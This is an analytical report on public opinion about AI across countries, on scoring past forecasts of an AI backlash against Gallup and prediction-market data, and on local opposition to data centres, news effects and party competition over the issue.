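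The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports that in the United States 31% thought AI would make society better and 40% worse, compared with 39% and 34% two years earlier.

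Brazil is among the most optimistic countries about AI in Public First's poll and among the most concerned in Pew's. The two firms asked different questions, so a country's place on the test's "worry" axis depends on which poll is used.

Even good data from a small set of countries would provide little evidence of whether worry and rank are related. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. With 15 countries, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.51 to be distinguished from chance, and with Pew's 37 it would have to exceed about 0.32.

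Differences in income could also explain a positive result. People in rich countries are more worried about AI, and they are also freer to name smaller problems because fewer of them are struggling to afford food or find work. Rich countries could therefore rank AI higher even if worry about AI had no effect, so a fair test would compare countries with similar incomes.

Gallup found that naming the economy was tied much more closely to people's feelings about their own household income than to GDP growth (a correlation of −0.43 with living comfortably, against 0.11 with growth). In countries where at least 5% named immigration, concern about it had little to do with the number of migrants. If the same is true of AI, a country's mood about it should matter more to how often people name it than how many people use it.

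But the jobs figures suggest that people's mood about AI does not easily carry over to what they worry about most. In Pew's 2026 survey, 76% of both Australians and South Koreans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, but in Ipsos' survey 19% of Australians chose unemployment as a worry, compared with 44% of South Koreans. Among Americans, 71% expected fewer jobs and 19% chose unemployment. On Pew's main question, more South Koreans were excited than concerned about AI, despite their pessimism about jobs.

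The table compares these figures, in per cent. A dash means АПН gives no figure for the country. "Missing" means no cross-national survey reports how often people there name AI among their country's problems.

| Country | More concerned than excited (Pew, 2026) | Expect AI to cut jobs (Pew, 2026) | Leading worry (Ipsos, May 2026) | AI's share as a national problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
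| Australia | 53 | 76 | Inflation, 49 | Missing |
| Brazil | 52 | – | Crime, 48 | Missing |
| Canada | 50 | 61 | Inflation, 52 | Missing |
| France | – | 60 | Inflation, 35 | Missing |
| Great Britain | – | 61 | Healthcare, 36 | 3 (Ipsos Issues Index, August 2026) |
| India | – | – | Unemployment, 46 | Missing |
| Japan | – | – | Inflation, 34 | Missing |
| Nigeria | Under 25 | 26 | Not surveyed | Missing |
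| South Africa | – | – | Unemployment, 64 | Missing |
| South Korea | Under 21 | 76 | Unemployment, 44 | Missing |
| United States | 52 | 71 | Inflation, 43 | 1 (Gallup, September 2026) |

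## Checking past predictions of a public backlash

Researchers, forecasters and policy analysts have predicted a public backlash against AI since at least 2023, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Forecasters who named a poll usually chose Gallup's most-important-problem question, and most of them expected the share of people naming AI to rise faster than Gallup found. A prediction of local opposition to data centres has been more accurate. Other predictions can't be checked because the people who made them never specified what a backlash would look like.

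### Four kinds of backlash

A backlash can mean that the public becomes more concerned about AI, that voters rank it higher as an issue, that people protest or fight local projects, or that legislators pass restrictive laws.

Any of these can happen without the others. In the United States, concern jumped by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, but the share of people naming technology to Gallup was still 1% or less three years later. In November 2026, the side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 local contests, but AI came last in Cygnal's poll of what drove people's votes.

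Restrictive laws are the hardest form of backlash to trace to public opinion. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, counts more than 1,200 AI-related bills that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, from simple disclosure rules to bans on new data centres. Most bills never become law, and legislators sometimes act on an issue few voters have raised with them. A prediction about law therefore needs to specify the kind of law and a date.

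### How to score a prediction

The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy the prediction word for word, including any "probably" or "could".
2. Note when the forecaster made it and when it falls due.
3. Choose the poll or other record that it implies, before looking up the result. If the forecaster named a poll, use that one.
4. Set a threshold that a stranger could apply, such as first place among the issues that voters name in an exit poll.
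5. Mark it as borne out, wrong, not yet due or too vague to score. If it makes two claims, mark each one.

Many predictions are too vague to score. McGuire quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that "there is going to be real pain" from AI's effect on jobs. Altman may be right, but he gives no date or measure.

Some forecasters give a probability. The usual way to mark it is the Brier score,

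*(p − o)²*

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1. A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten.

### Forecasts of Gallup's figure for 2025

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the best-documented test. Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to make forecasts for the end of 2025, including the share of Americans whose answer to Gallup's question would fall under "advancement of computers/technology", averaged over the latest four monthly polls.

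The respondents differed from the general public. Most worked in or had studied AI, half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People with those beliefs have good reason to expect others to become alarmed.

Their median forecast was 2%. The result was 0.625%. The organisers had given them the average for the last four months of 2024, 0.38%, so a simple comparison is with someone who forecast no change:

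| Forecast | Share (%) | Error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change from late 2024 | 0.38 | 0.25 too low |
| Metaculus | 1.15 | 0.53 too high |
| Median of the AI Digest survey | 2 | 1.38 too high |

The middle row is the latest estimate from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, for its question *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most*... The survey's error was more than five times that of the no-change forecast, and sampling error cannot explain it. If the true share had been 2%, about 48 people in the four polls' effective sample of 2,400 would have named technology, but the polls' 0.625% corresponds to 15.

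Forecasters could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Of the 111 usable ranges, 81 contained it, compared with about 89 expected under good calibration. This is only weak evidence of mild overconfidence, because all 111 people were forecasting the same number, which amounts to a single test.

Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, mostly with play money, split the same figure into seven bands. Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most*... had these odds on 16 December 2024:

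| Band (%) | Probability | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–0.2 | 11% | 0.012 |
| 0.21–0.5 | 20% | 0.040 |
| 0.51–1 (the result) | 18% | 0.672 |
| 1.01–2 | 17% | 0.029 |
| 2.01–5 | 16% | 0.026 |
| 5.01–10 | 10% | 0.010 |
| Over 10 | 8% | 0.006 |
| Total | 100% | 0.795 |

With several bands, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors and runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Giving each of the seven bands an equal chance would have scored 0.857, and the traders did only slightly better. They put a 34% probability on a figure above 2%, which Gallup has not recorded in any month of this period.

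The result is less certain than its three decimal places suggest, because it depends on how the organisers counted the asterisks Gallup uses for shares below 0.5%. Four of Gallup's rounded figures cannot average 0.625%, so the organisers must have given the asterisks some value above zero. If they had counted them as zero, the average would have been at most 0.5%, and the next band down, 0.21–0.5%, would have won. The traders' score would hardly have changed, at 0.755. But someone who had bet everything on that lower band, where the figure stood in late 2024, would have gone from the worst possible score to a perfect one.

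Traders could also bet on whether Gallup's figure would reach 1%, 2% or 5% before the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve* lists the odds as of 13 September, and Manifold's *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* lists them as of 15 December. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, the researcher Ajeya Cotra puts Gallup's figure for December 2025 at 1%, which meets the threshold in the first row.

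| Threshold | Odds, 13 September | Odds, 15 December | Reached? | Brier score, September | Brier score, December |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 53% | 22% | Yes | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 2% | 44% | 12% | No | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 21% | 11% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The September odds gave the figure a 53% chance of reaching 1% and a 44% chance of reaching 2%. That implied that a figure that reached 1% would go on to 2% about five times in six within three and a half months, which nothing in Gallup's record supported. By December the traders had corrected the error on the higher thresholds. They then lost on the lowest, though because Gallup rounds its figures, a single respondent may have made the difference.

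### Whether Americans would warm to AI

In December 2024, traders on Manifold put a 59% chance on Gallup finding that opinion of AI had improved in 2025. Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share answering "more good than harm" had risen from 10% in 2023 to 13% in 2024, and the traders apparently expected the rise to continue.

The figure fell from 13% to 12%. The 59% forecast has a Brier score of 0.59², or 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. A one-point fall is well within sampling error, so it is not evidence of a backlash. But only a rise would have counted as "yes", and an unchanged 13% would have counted as "no", so a trader with no idea which way opinion was moving should still have given a probability below 50%.

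Two forecasts of public concern about AI at the end of 2026 point in opposite directions because they use different questions, so both could turn out right. Cotra expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by 4 points, on a question from the pollster David Shor that had recently given a similar lead. On Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, which uses YouGov's polls, traders gave about an 86% chance that people who see mostly drawbacks would outnumber those who see mostly benefits.

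### Stigma, protest and elections

In an early prediction, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that "an intense public anti-AI backlash is likely to develop" if enough people lost jobs to AI, felt outraged by it or feared for human survival. He thought there was a "fairly high" chance that by 2043 a backlash would be strong enough to slow the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks.

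He proposed that a backlash would work through moral stigma. If the public came to see AI research as evil, talented people would leave the field, investors would avoid it, and suppliers such as cloud-computing firms and banks would refuse to serve it. Governments would then find it easier to pass restrictions, as they did with chemical weapons and human cloning. He expected job losses to be one trigger, within 5 to 20 years (2028 to 2043).

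Miller's prediction is not yet due, and part of it cannot be scored because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without a backlash. Some of its steps can be checked, and the early evidence goes against him. The combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI rose from about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 to $30.4 billion a year later, according to Epoch AI, so customers were not shunning the industry. Miller finished the essay in May 2023, during the only large rise in concern about AI that Pew has recorded in the United States, and concern stayed flat in the three years after that rise.

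Miller also asked his Twitter followers how likely a strong, organised backlash was within 20 years. *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash* reports that about 69% of the 1,106 people who gave an estimate put it above 20%. Miller warned that they were not a representative sample. A 20% chance spread evenly over 20 years is about 1.1% a year, so several years without a backlash are only weak evidence against that forecast. One reader replied that the effective altruism community, where Miller posted the results, underestimated the likelihood of a backlash because many people had not noticed recent progress and would be frightened once they did.

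There is a good argument for expecting the public to react early to AI. An oil spill is a familiar accident that people do not usually take as a sign of many more to come. Harm from a technology that few people understand, and that improves every year, is more likely to make them think about what comes next. The 2023 jump in concern fits this argument, because it came before AI had cost many people their jobs. Salience did not rise in turn, which fits the argument less well.

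*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, includes "a 10,000 person anti-AI protest in DC" in late 2026. The group presents the scenario as a best guess with a great deal of uncertainty. The protest prediction can be checked against crowd counts in Washington up to 31 December 2026. Polls are less suitable because 10,000 people is about one American in 34,000, so Gallup's sample might not include any of the protesters. The scenario also gives the leading AI company 25% public approval and 60% disapproval in July 2027.

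The scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote an earlier scenario in 2021 about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the earlier scenario's accuracy but lists among its errors a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. In this case, the forecaster predicted the technology better than its effect on politics.

The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, predicted in 2025 that opposition to data centres would take the United States "by storm" and sway some midterm or governors' races in 2026. Before the November vote, the report graded its own prediction "Partial" because critics of data centres had won primaries. The local ballot results support the claim about widespread opposition, at least in the places that voted on the question.

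It is still unclear whether AI swayed any race. Cygnal found that AI drove the vote of about 1% of people. Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so AI could have decided a race with a 2-point margin only if almost all of that 1% switched in the same direction. A race with a half-point margin would need only a quarter of them to switch. AI could therefore have decided a very close contest, but the prediction doesn't name one, so its second claim is too vague to score.

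### Predictions that have not come due

Cotra forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as an issue in Gallup's December 2026 poll, with a 20% chance of 1% or less and a 20% chance of more than 7%. From January to September 2026, Gallup never recorded more than 1%. A 1% result in December would be at the low edge of her range. By her own account, her forecast for 2025 was too high. She calls the measure awkward and would prefer to forecast AI's median rank among issues, but she knows of no regular poll that provides it.

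Forecasts for 2028 are much higher. On Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*..., the combined estimate for January 2028 was 11.7% in July 2026, about the share that named inflation in Gallup's July 2026 poll. The estimate was down from 19.3% in August 2025, according to an earlier copy of the question. Metaculus lists several reasons to expect a lower figure, including that the public is preoccupied with the economy, immigration and government and "has no idea about technology".

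To go from 1% in September 2026 to 11.7% in January 2028, the share would have to double about every four and a half months. Over 2025 it grew by a factor of about 1.6, and steady growth at the recent rate would not be enough. A sudden event could produce such a rise, since the share naming war in the Middle East went from under 0.5% to 8% in two months in early 2026.

McGuire predicts that no issue will matter more than AI policy in the 2028 US presidential election. He accepts that this will sound absurd to most Americans, and calls AI a "total nonfactor" in 2024. He argues that the abilities of the leading AI models double about every four months, so the best models of 2028 will be about 250 times as capable as those of early 2026, and voters will feel the effects in their own lives. An exit poll that asks voters to name the country's most important issue would show whether he was right.

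In February 2026 traders on Manifold gave AI a 66% chance of being among the top five issues on Gallup's importance rating before the 2028 election. They gave a 67% chance that AI would rank at least as high as abortion on Gallup's most-important-problem question that year, up from 51% in December 2024. The second outcome would not take much public concern about AI, since abortion and technology were already tied at 1% in September 2026, mainly because so few people name abortion. Checking a prediction that compares AI with another issue therefore includes checking whether AI rose or the other issue fell.

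The table gives each prediction's mark as of 5 December 2026. Where the forecaster named no measure, the table uses the closest available record.

| Prediction | Made | Kind of backlash | Measure and threshold | Mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miller: backlash strong enough to slow AGI by 2043 | May 2023 | Stigma, leading to law | None for the slowing of AGI | Not yet due; partly too vague |
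| AI Digest survey: 2% name technology | Around the end of 2024 | Salience | Gallup, four-month average at the end of 2025 | Wrong (0.625%) |
| Manifold: 59% chance that opinion of AI improves | December 2024 | Concern (expected to ease) | Gallup, over 13% "more good than harm" in 2025 | Did not happen (12%); Brier score 0.35 |
| AI Futures Project: 10,000 protesters in Washington | April 2025 | Protest | Crowd count by 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
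| State of AI Report: data-centre opposition spreads | 2025 | Local opposition | Results of local ballots in 2026 | Borne out where people voted on it |
| State of AI Report: it sways some 2026 races | 2025 | Local opposition | A named race that it decided | Too vague |
| Cotra: 2% name technology | Early 2026 | Salience | Gallup, December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Manifold: 66% chance of a top-five issue | February 2026 | Salience | Gallup's importance rating before the 2028 election | Not yet due |
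| McGuire: most important issue | 2026 | Salience | First place in a 2028 exit poll | Not yet due |
| Metaculus: 11.7% name AI or technology | July 2026 | Salience | Gallup, January 2028 | Not yet due |

### Whether the errors lean one way

The AI Digest survey, Metaculus and Cotra all overestimated how salient AI would become in 2025. They were all forecasting the same number, so their shared error may not show a consistent bias. If AI had caused a national scandal that November, all three might have been too low. Gallup's figure for December 2026 will provide a second test.

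The same forecasters overestimated how fast people would come to see AI as a national problem, but underestimated how fast people would start paying for it. Their median forecast for the three companies' revenue was $16 billion, about half the true figure, so they were not simply too excited about AI.

The people with the most dramatic views of AI did not make the worst forecasts of public opinion. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by the AI Futures Project, reports that the group's own staff, including Kokotajlo, did particularly well on public salience compared with other participants. Someone can expect superhuman AI within a few years and also expect voters to keep talking about other issues, such as grocery prices, in the meantime.

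Some evidence suggests that forecasters confused concern with salience. Epoch AI read participants' reasons and found that some of those who forecast more than about 5% expected attention to spike because of job losses and growing worry about AI safety. Those reasons could explain why people would worry about AI, but they do not show that people would rank it above the cost of living. Epoch AI's article makes a similar mistake when it concludes that forecasters overestimated "public concern about AI". Gallup's question measures salience, and Pew found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI that year. McGuire also moves from concern to salience, citing a poll in which 46% of voters felt negative about AI and 26% positive, but his argument does not depend on this because it rests mainly on disruption still to come.

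Most participants in the survey cannot have mistaken Gallup's question for a measure of worry. They had seen that the starting figure was 0.38%, and anyone who made that mistake would have answered higher than 2%. They probably expected rising worry to turn into top-of-mind answers sooner than it did. Epoch AI offers a simpler explanation, that many people picked a small round number such as 1% or 2%.

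### Too early, or in the wrong poll

A forecaster marked "wrong" can reply that the backlash is just late. Voters have not yet seen job losses as large as Miller and McGuire expect, and opinion could change quickly once they do. This is a fair defence of the general idea, but a forecast that gave a date was still wrong. Anyone who makes this defence should give a new date and a new figure, as Metaculus' forecasters have in effect done for January 2028. If the figure is still near 1% then, the general idea will also be in doubt.

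The other reply is that the backlash did not show up in answers to Gallup's question, which records only what people think of first. By November 2026, opponents of data centres were winning local votes almost everywhere they stood. Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. In the same set of polls, 57% of Americans said AI was moving too fast and 69% expected AI smarter than humans to do mostly harm. Someone who predicted "a backlash" in 2023 and meant local resistance can reasonably claim to have been right.

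The AI Digest participants cannot make the same claim, because they were forecasting only Gallup's figure. Supporters of a looser prediction may search for whichever measure went up. Suppose there are ten independent measures of hostility to AI, and each has a 10% chance of jumping in a given year for no lasting reason. The chance that at least one jumps is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A forecaster who can choose the measure afterwards would therefore seem right in most years, whether or not the public had turned against AI.

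## What raises or lowers AI's rank

Most forecasters expected growing worry about AI to push it up the list of national problems faster than it did. Any issue's rank on such a list depends on events that people feel directly, news coverage, competition from other issues, party campaigns and the words campaigners use, so these factors could explain the delay.

Most of the evidence on what changes AI's rank is based on timing. If AI's rank rises after a scandal, the scandal may be the reason, but so may anything else that happened that month. Experiments give stronger evidence because researchers randomly choose who is exposed to a possible cause, so a later difference between the groups comes either from that cause or from chance. However, the few experiments on this subject measure something slightly different from rank. Other explanations are plausible conjectures that nobody has collected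 data to test.

### Jobs

In Britain, the share of adults who picked employment from the ONS list of important issues rose from 31% in June 2024 to 41% in June 2025 and 54% in June 2026. Over the same two years, the share choosing the cost of living hardly changed (87% to 88%) and the share choosing the NHS fell from 87% to 78%, so the rise for employment was not simply the result of people choosing more issues.

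The simplest explanation for Britons' renewed concern about unemployment is a weaker labour market. The unemployment rate rose from just over 4% in mid-2024 to about 5% at the end of 2025. In Ipsos' *Issues Index* (2026), unprompted mentions of unemployment fell to a record low of 2% in September 2022 and March 2023, when the unemployment rate was close to a fifty-year low. They were back up to 11% by July 2026.

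AI may also play a part in concern about employment. In an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people, reported in King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI, 57% expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates, and 32% thought AI was already mainly replacing workers. But these questions mentioned AI, so the answers do not show whether people were thinking of AI when they ticked "employment" in the ONS survey.

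A rough comparison by age suggests that fear of AI is not the main reason people mention unemployment. If it were, younger adults should mention unemployment far more often than older ones, because they are more worried about AI. In June 2026, nearly half of adults under 50 told the ONS that AI could put their job at risk, compared with 24% of those aged 50 to 69 and 4% of those aged 70 and over. But in Ipsos' July poll, 13% of people aged 18 to 34 mentioned unemployment, compared with 11% of those aged 35 to 54 and 10% of those aged 55 and over. The gap by ethnic background was much larger, at 25% of ethnic-minority respondents and 8% of white ones. Unequal job prospects explain that gap more easily than AI does.

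Older people could still be thinking of their families. Half of parents with children under 30 told King's College London that they worried about AI's effect on their child's career. Even so, the age pattern suggests that the labour market accounts for more of the rise than AI. The ONS is better placed than outside analysts to test this, because in June 2026 it asked the same 3,510 people about important issues and about AI's threat to their jobs. It could check whether those who feel threatened by AI choose employment more often.

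Job fears may do little for AI's own rank in any case, because pollsters count anyone who simply says "unemployment" under a different heading.

### Data centres

A planned data centre gives people a local reason to care about AI. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) describes how disputes develop. A developer takes options on land and negotiates with officials over power, water and tax breaks, often in confidence. Residents may hear of the plan only after officials have committed to it. Opponents then press the council to pause new applications or tighten the rules. When residents of Waterloo, Iowa, learned that their city had offered a developer tax breaks and land for one dollar, they demanded a pause, and the council adopted one.

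Opponents of data centers object to noise, water use and the loss of land, but electricity is a central complaint. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found many about power demand and strain on the grid. One post compared a proposed 800-megawatt campus to a "new city" that would use nearly five times as much power as all the local homes, businesses and public buildings combined. About 13% of the opposing posts were mainly political, about who benefits and who pays. Reddit users are not a cross-section of voters, so the study is better evidence of which arguments opponents make than of how many people hold each one.

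*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity lowered average residential electricity prices by about 0.4%, which amounted to a fall of about 6% for the average customer between 2019 and 2024. Much of a bill pays for fixed costs such as power lines. If a network costs $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, those costs add 10 cents to each kilowatt-hour. If a data centre buys another 250 million, they add only 8 cents, unless the utility has to build more lines or power stations.

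Watten and colleagues used a 1947 plan for interstate highways to test whether data centres affect electricity prices. The plan helps predict where companies later built data centres, and they argue that it has no other link to recent electricity prices after allowing for population and economic output. Critics could dispute that, since highways also shaped where industry settled. Two of the three authors work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund. The data end in 2024, before most of the building that voters objected to in 2026, and the researchers warn that a supply shortage could reverse the effect.

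A higher electricity bill can affect how people vote even if they are wrong about its cause. Average electricity prices rose by 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, roughly in line with other prices, but a household that sees its bill rise while a company builds a data centre nearby may well connect the two.

On 3 November 2026, opponents of data centres won almost every local vote. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) and *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) name many of the contests, 21 of which were in Ohio. Miklian gives the vote shares for two Ohio cities that differ sharply in their politics.

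| Place | What voters decided on | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Piqua, Ohio | Banning data centres; recalling the mayor and two commissioners who backed a $1 billion Meta project | Both passed |
| Trenton, Ohio (77% for Trump in 2024) | Data-centre restrictions | 79.7% for the restrictive side |
| Granville, Ohio (65% for Harris in 2024) | Banning data centres | 82.4% for the restrictive side |
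| Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, Ohio | Banning data centres that use more than 25 megawatts | All passed |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Four rezonings for development | All failed |
| Edgewater, Florida | Writing a ban into the city charter | Passed |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Extra review of industrial projects, including data centres | Failed |

Miklian counts 42 questions and no defeats for opponents, while the figures Mills reports give 41 contests and one defeat. The counts probably differ because Miklian included only questions specific to data centres, while Harwood's measure also covered other industrial projects. Across Miklian's 42 questions, the restrictive side won between 60.1% and 88.3% of the vote, with a median of 77.2%. Of the 38 places Miklian could match to 2024 results, 29 had voted for Trump.

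By October 2026, before the election, local governments in 445 counties had already adopted 603 restrictions, 534 of them that year. In the first six months after a company announced a project, a county's monthly chance of adopting its first restriction was 1.76 percentage points higher than otherwise. That is a large increase, since such decisions occurred about once in every 1,000 county-months over the whole period. This is evidence from timing, but it is better than most because Miklian compared counties within the same calendar month, which removed the effect of any national mood they shared.

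Of the 445 counties that acted, 256 had no recorded project, so fear of a future one or the example of other places must have been enough. Miklian's abstract describes a strong spillover between neighbouring counties, but the estimate behind it is weaker. A neighbour with a shared opposition group raised the monthly chance of a restriction by an estimated 5.76 points, with an interval from −1.22 to 12.73, which includes no effect.

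Local disputes over data centres have barely moved AI in national rankings. Gallup's technology category stood at 1% in September, in the same year that councils adopted nearly nine in ten of the restrictions on data centres. One reason may be that the disputes are local. If a fifth of Americans lived in counties with a dispute, and one in twenty of them called data centres the country's biggest problem, the national figure would be only 1%. Most opponents would probably not go that far, since people can oppose a nearby data centre without considering it the country's biggest problem. Importance ratings are more likely to show the effect, and Gallup's 30% for data-centre construction suggests that there is one.

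### News and incidents

Experiments show that news can make people see an issue as more important. In a study published in 1982, Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder showed volunteers in New Haven, Connecticut, edited evening news programmes over several days. People who saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defences came to rate defence as a more important problem.

The amount of news coverage does not fully explain AI's rank, which would otherwise have risen years ago. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in news about AI. The tone of coverage may also have changed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an analysis of *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 that found coverage had moved from largely optimistic to more critical. Stories about products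 and share prices may not lead readers to think of AI as a national problem the way stories about weak defences did, but this is conjecture.

News coverage may change people's opinions of AI more than how highly they rank it as an issue. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares Swiss surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release. Acceptance of AI fell, and more people wanted humans to keep control, particularly over decisions such as medical diagnosis. Swiss media reported heavily on AI between the two surveys, and the paper suggests that stories about chatbots' errors and biases contributed to the change. It does not test this explanation, and people had also started using chatbots themselves, which may have affected their views.

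In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) compared online searches about AI with events in the news. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, that year's statement on extinction risk, and the international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots, including Adam Raine, whose death led to a lawsuit.

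The polls moved much less than the searches. The table sets some events of 2025 and 2026 against the nearest American readings.

| Event | Poll reading before | Poll reading after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025: the Chinese firm DeepSeek's chatbot sets off a fall in US technology shares | 51% more concerned than excited (Pew, August 2024) | 50% (Pew, June 2025) |
| Late August 2025: reports on Adam Raine's death | 0.38% name technology (Gallup, average of the last four polls of 2024) | 0.625% (last four polls of 2025), then under 0.5% (January 2026) |
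| March 2026: seven technology firms sign a White House pledge on electricity prices | Under 0.5% name technology (Gallup, February) | 1% (April), then under 0.5% (May) |

The two small rises in Gallup's figures could both be chance, and both had disappeared by the next reading. The table rules out a large, lasting jump after any of these events, but not a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8%, which Gallup's sample is too small to detect. Searches come from whoever is curious that week, so a spike can involve only a small part of the public.

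Local news seems to help people organise. Miklian found recorded protests or other citizen action in 22 of 95 US counties where reporters had covered a data-centre project by the month of its announcement, and in 9 of 96 counties without such coverage. Councils in the two groups were about equally likely to adopt a restriction over the next five months (11 of 82 with coverage and 10 of 82 without). Protest might also lead to coverage, since reporters go where residents are already angry.

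### War, prices and the issue-attention cycle

As the Iran war pushed the Middle East up Gallup's list between February and April 2026, mentions of immigration fell from 20% to 11%, while inflation rose from 8% to 11%. This looks like crowding out, where one issue takes attention from another. Respondents could name both the war and immigration, but most people give Gallup only one or two answers.

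AI already ranked too low to fall in those months, and its best month in the first half of the year was April, when the war was at its peak. If other issues crowded out AI, they must have done so by keeping it from rising, which polls cannot show.

Competition from the war and high prices can explain part of AI's low rank, but people also consider AI less important. Importance ratings let respondents rate every issue highly, so if competition were the only cause, AI should rate about as well as other issues. In AP-NORC's October poll, AI still rated far below both the war and the economy.

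In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs argued that many issues pass through a five-stage issue-attention cycle. First, experts worry while the public takes little notice. Second, a dramatic event alarms people, who expect a quick solution. Third, they begin to see how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Fourth, interest fades as some people lose heart, others get bored and a new issue arrives. Fifth, public attention stays low, with occasional revivals, though new laws or agencies created at the issue's peak often remain.

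The British record contains several steep falls. The figures below, from Ipsos, are shares of adults who mentioned each issue.

| Issue | High point | Later low | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covid | 85%, April 2020 | 1%, September 2022 | 2 years 5 months |
| Inflation | 54%, August 2022 | 17%, January 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| Environment and climate change | 40%, November 2021 | 5%, April 2026 | 4 years 5 months |
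| Immigration | 56%, September 2015 | 5%, April 2020 | 4 years 7 months |
| Europe and Brexit | 72%, April 2019 | 2%, August 2024 | 5 years 4 months |

These issues fell for different reasons. Concern about Covid fell as the danger did, though it returned to 62% in December 2021 as a new variant spread. Concern about immigration reached its low in the month Covid peaked and was back at 51% by September 2025, so the pandemic had displaced it without changing many minds. During the pandemic, crime also fell to its lowest score ever, 3% in October 2020, and defence and foreign affairs fell to 2%. Part of the fall in concern about immigration and Brexit may come from Ipsos' switch from home to telephone interviews in April 2020.

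The environment is the closest match to Downs's account. Mentions of it peaked during the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. Russia invaded Ukraine four months later, and by August 2022 more than half of adults were mentioning inflation. Competition from other issues fits only the start of the environment's fall. Mentions of inflation had dropped back to 17% by January 2025, but mentions of the environment kept falling, to 5% in April 2026, when the climate problem was no closer to a solution. Loss of interest fits better, perhaps helped by the return of immigration as a concern.

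In 2026, AI resembled an issue in the first stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, because experts were alarmed but the public seldom mentioned it. This is conjecture, since the cycle has no timetable and some issues never follow it. The health service, for example, has stayed near the top of the British list for decades. Downs thought an issue was most likely to fade if only a minority suffered from it, if the majority or some powerful group gained from the arrangements that caused it, and if it was not exciting enough to hold the public's interest. Data centres fit the first two conditions fairly well. AI as a whole may not fit the third, because new models keep making news.

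The British figures suggest that an alarming event could push AI to a high but brief peak. An issue at 40% can lose most of that within a few years, even if nobody has dealt with it.

### Party competition

Issue ownership could raise AI's rank, because a party that voters trust more on AI has a reason to keep talking about it. In a 1996 study of American presidential elections, the political scientist John Petrocik argued that some ownership lasts for decades because it reflects the groups each party represents. Other ownership is temporary, like a lease, and a party gains it when its rival governs badly. Such an advantage can end, as it did on economic policy. Daniller and colleagues report that more Americans agreed with the Republicans on the economy before Donald Trump's second term, but that by July 2026 the parties were about level, at 37% for the Democrats and 36% for the Republicans.

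In the same Pew survey, the Republicans led by 14 points on crime and the Democrats by 14 on healthcare, but neither had a clear lead on AI. Other polls in 2026 had different results. The *New York Times* and Siena gave the Republicans a small edge on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* describes a "significant advantage" for the Democrats among 1,074 likely voters in September. After the election, NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported a 21-point Democratic lead.

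| Poll | Who answered | Subject | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, July, in Daniller and colleagues | 3,554 adults | AI policy | Republicans 23%, Democrats 22%, neither 51% |
| *New York Times*/Siena | Voters | AI | Small Republican edge |
| Rasmussen Reports, September | 1,074 likely voters | AI | Clear Democratic advantage |
| Hart Research, November, in NJTODAY.NEWS | Battleground voters | AI data centres | Democrats ahead by 21 points |

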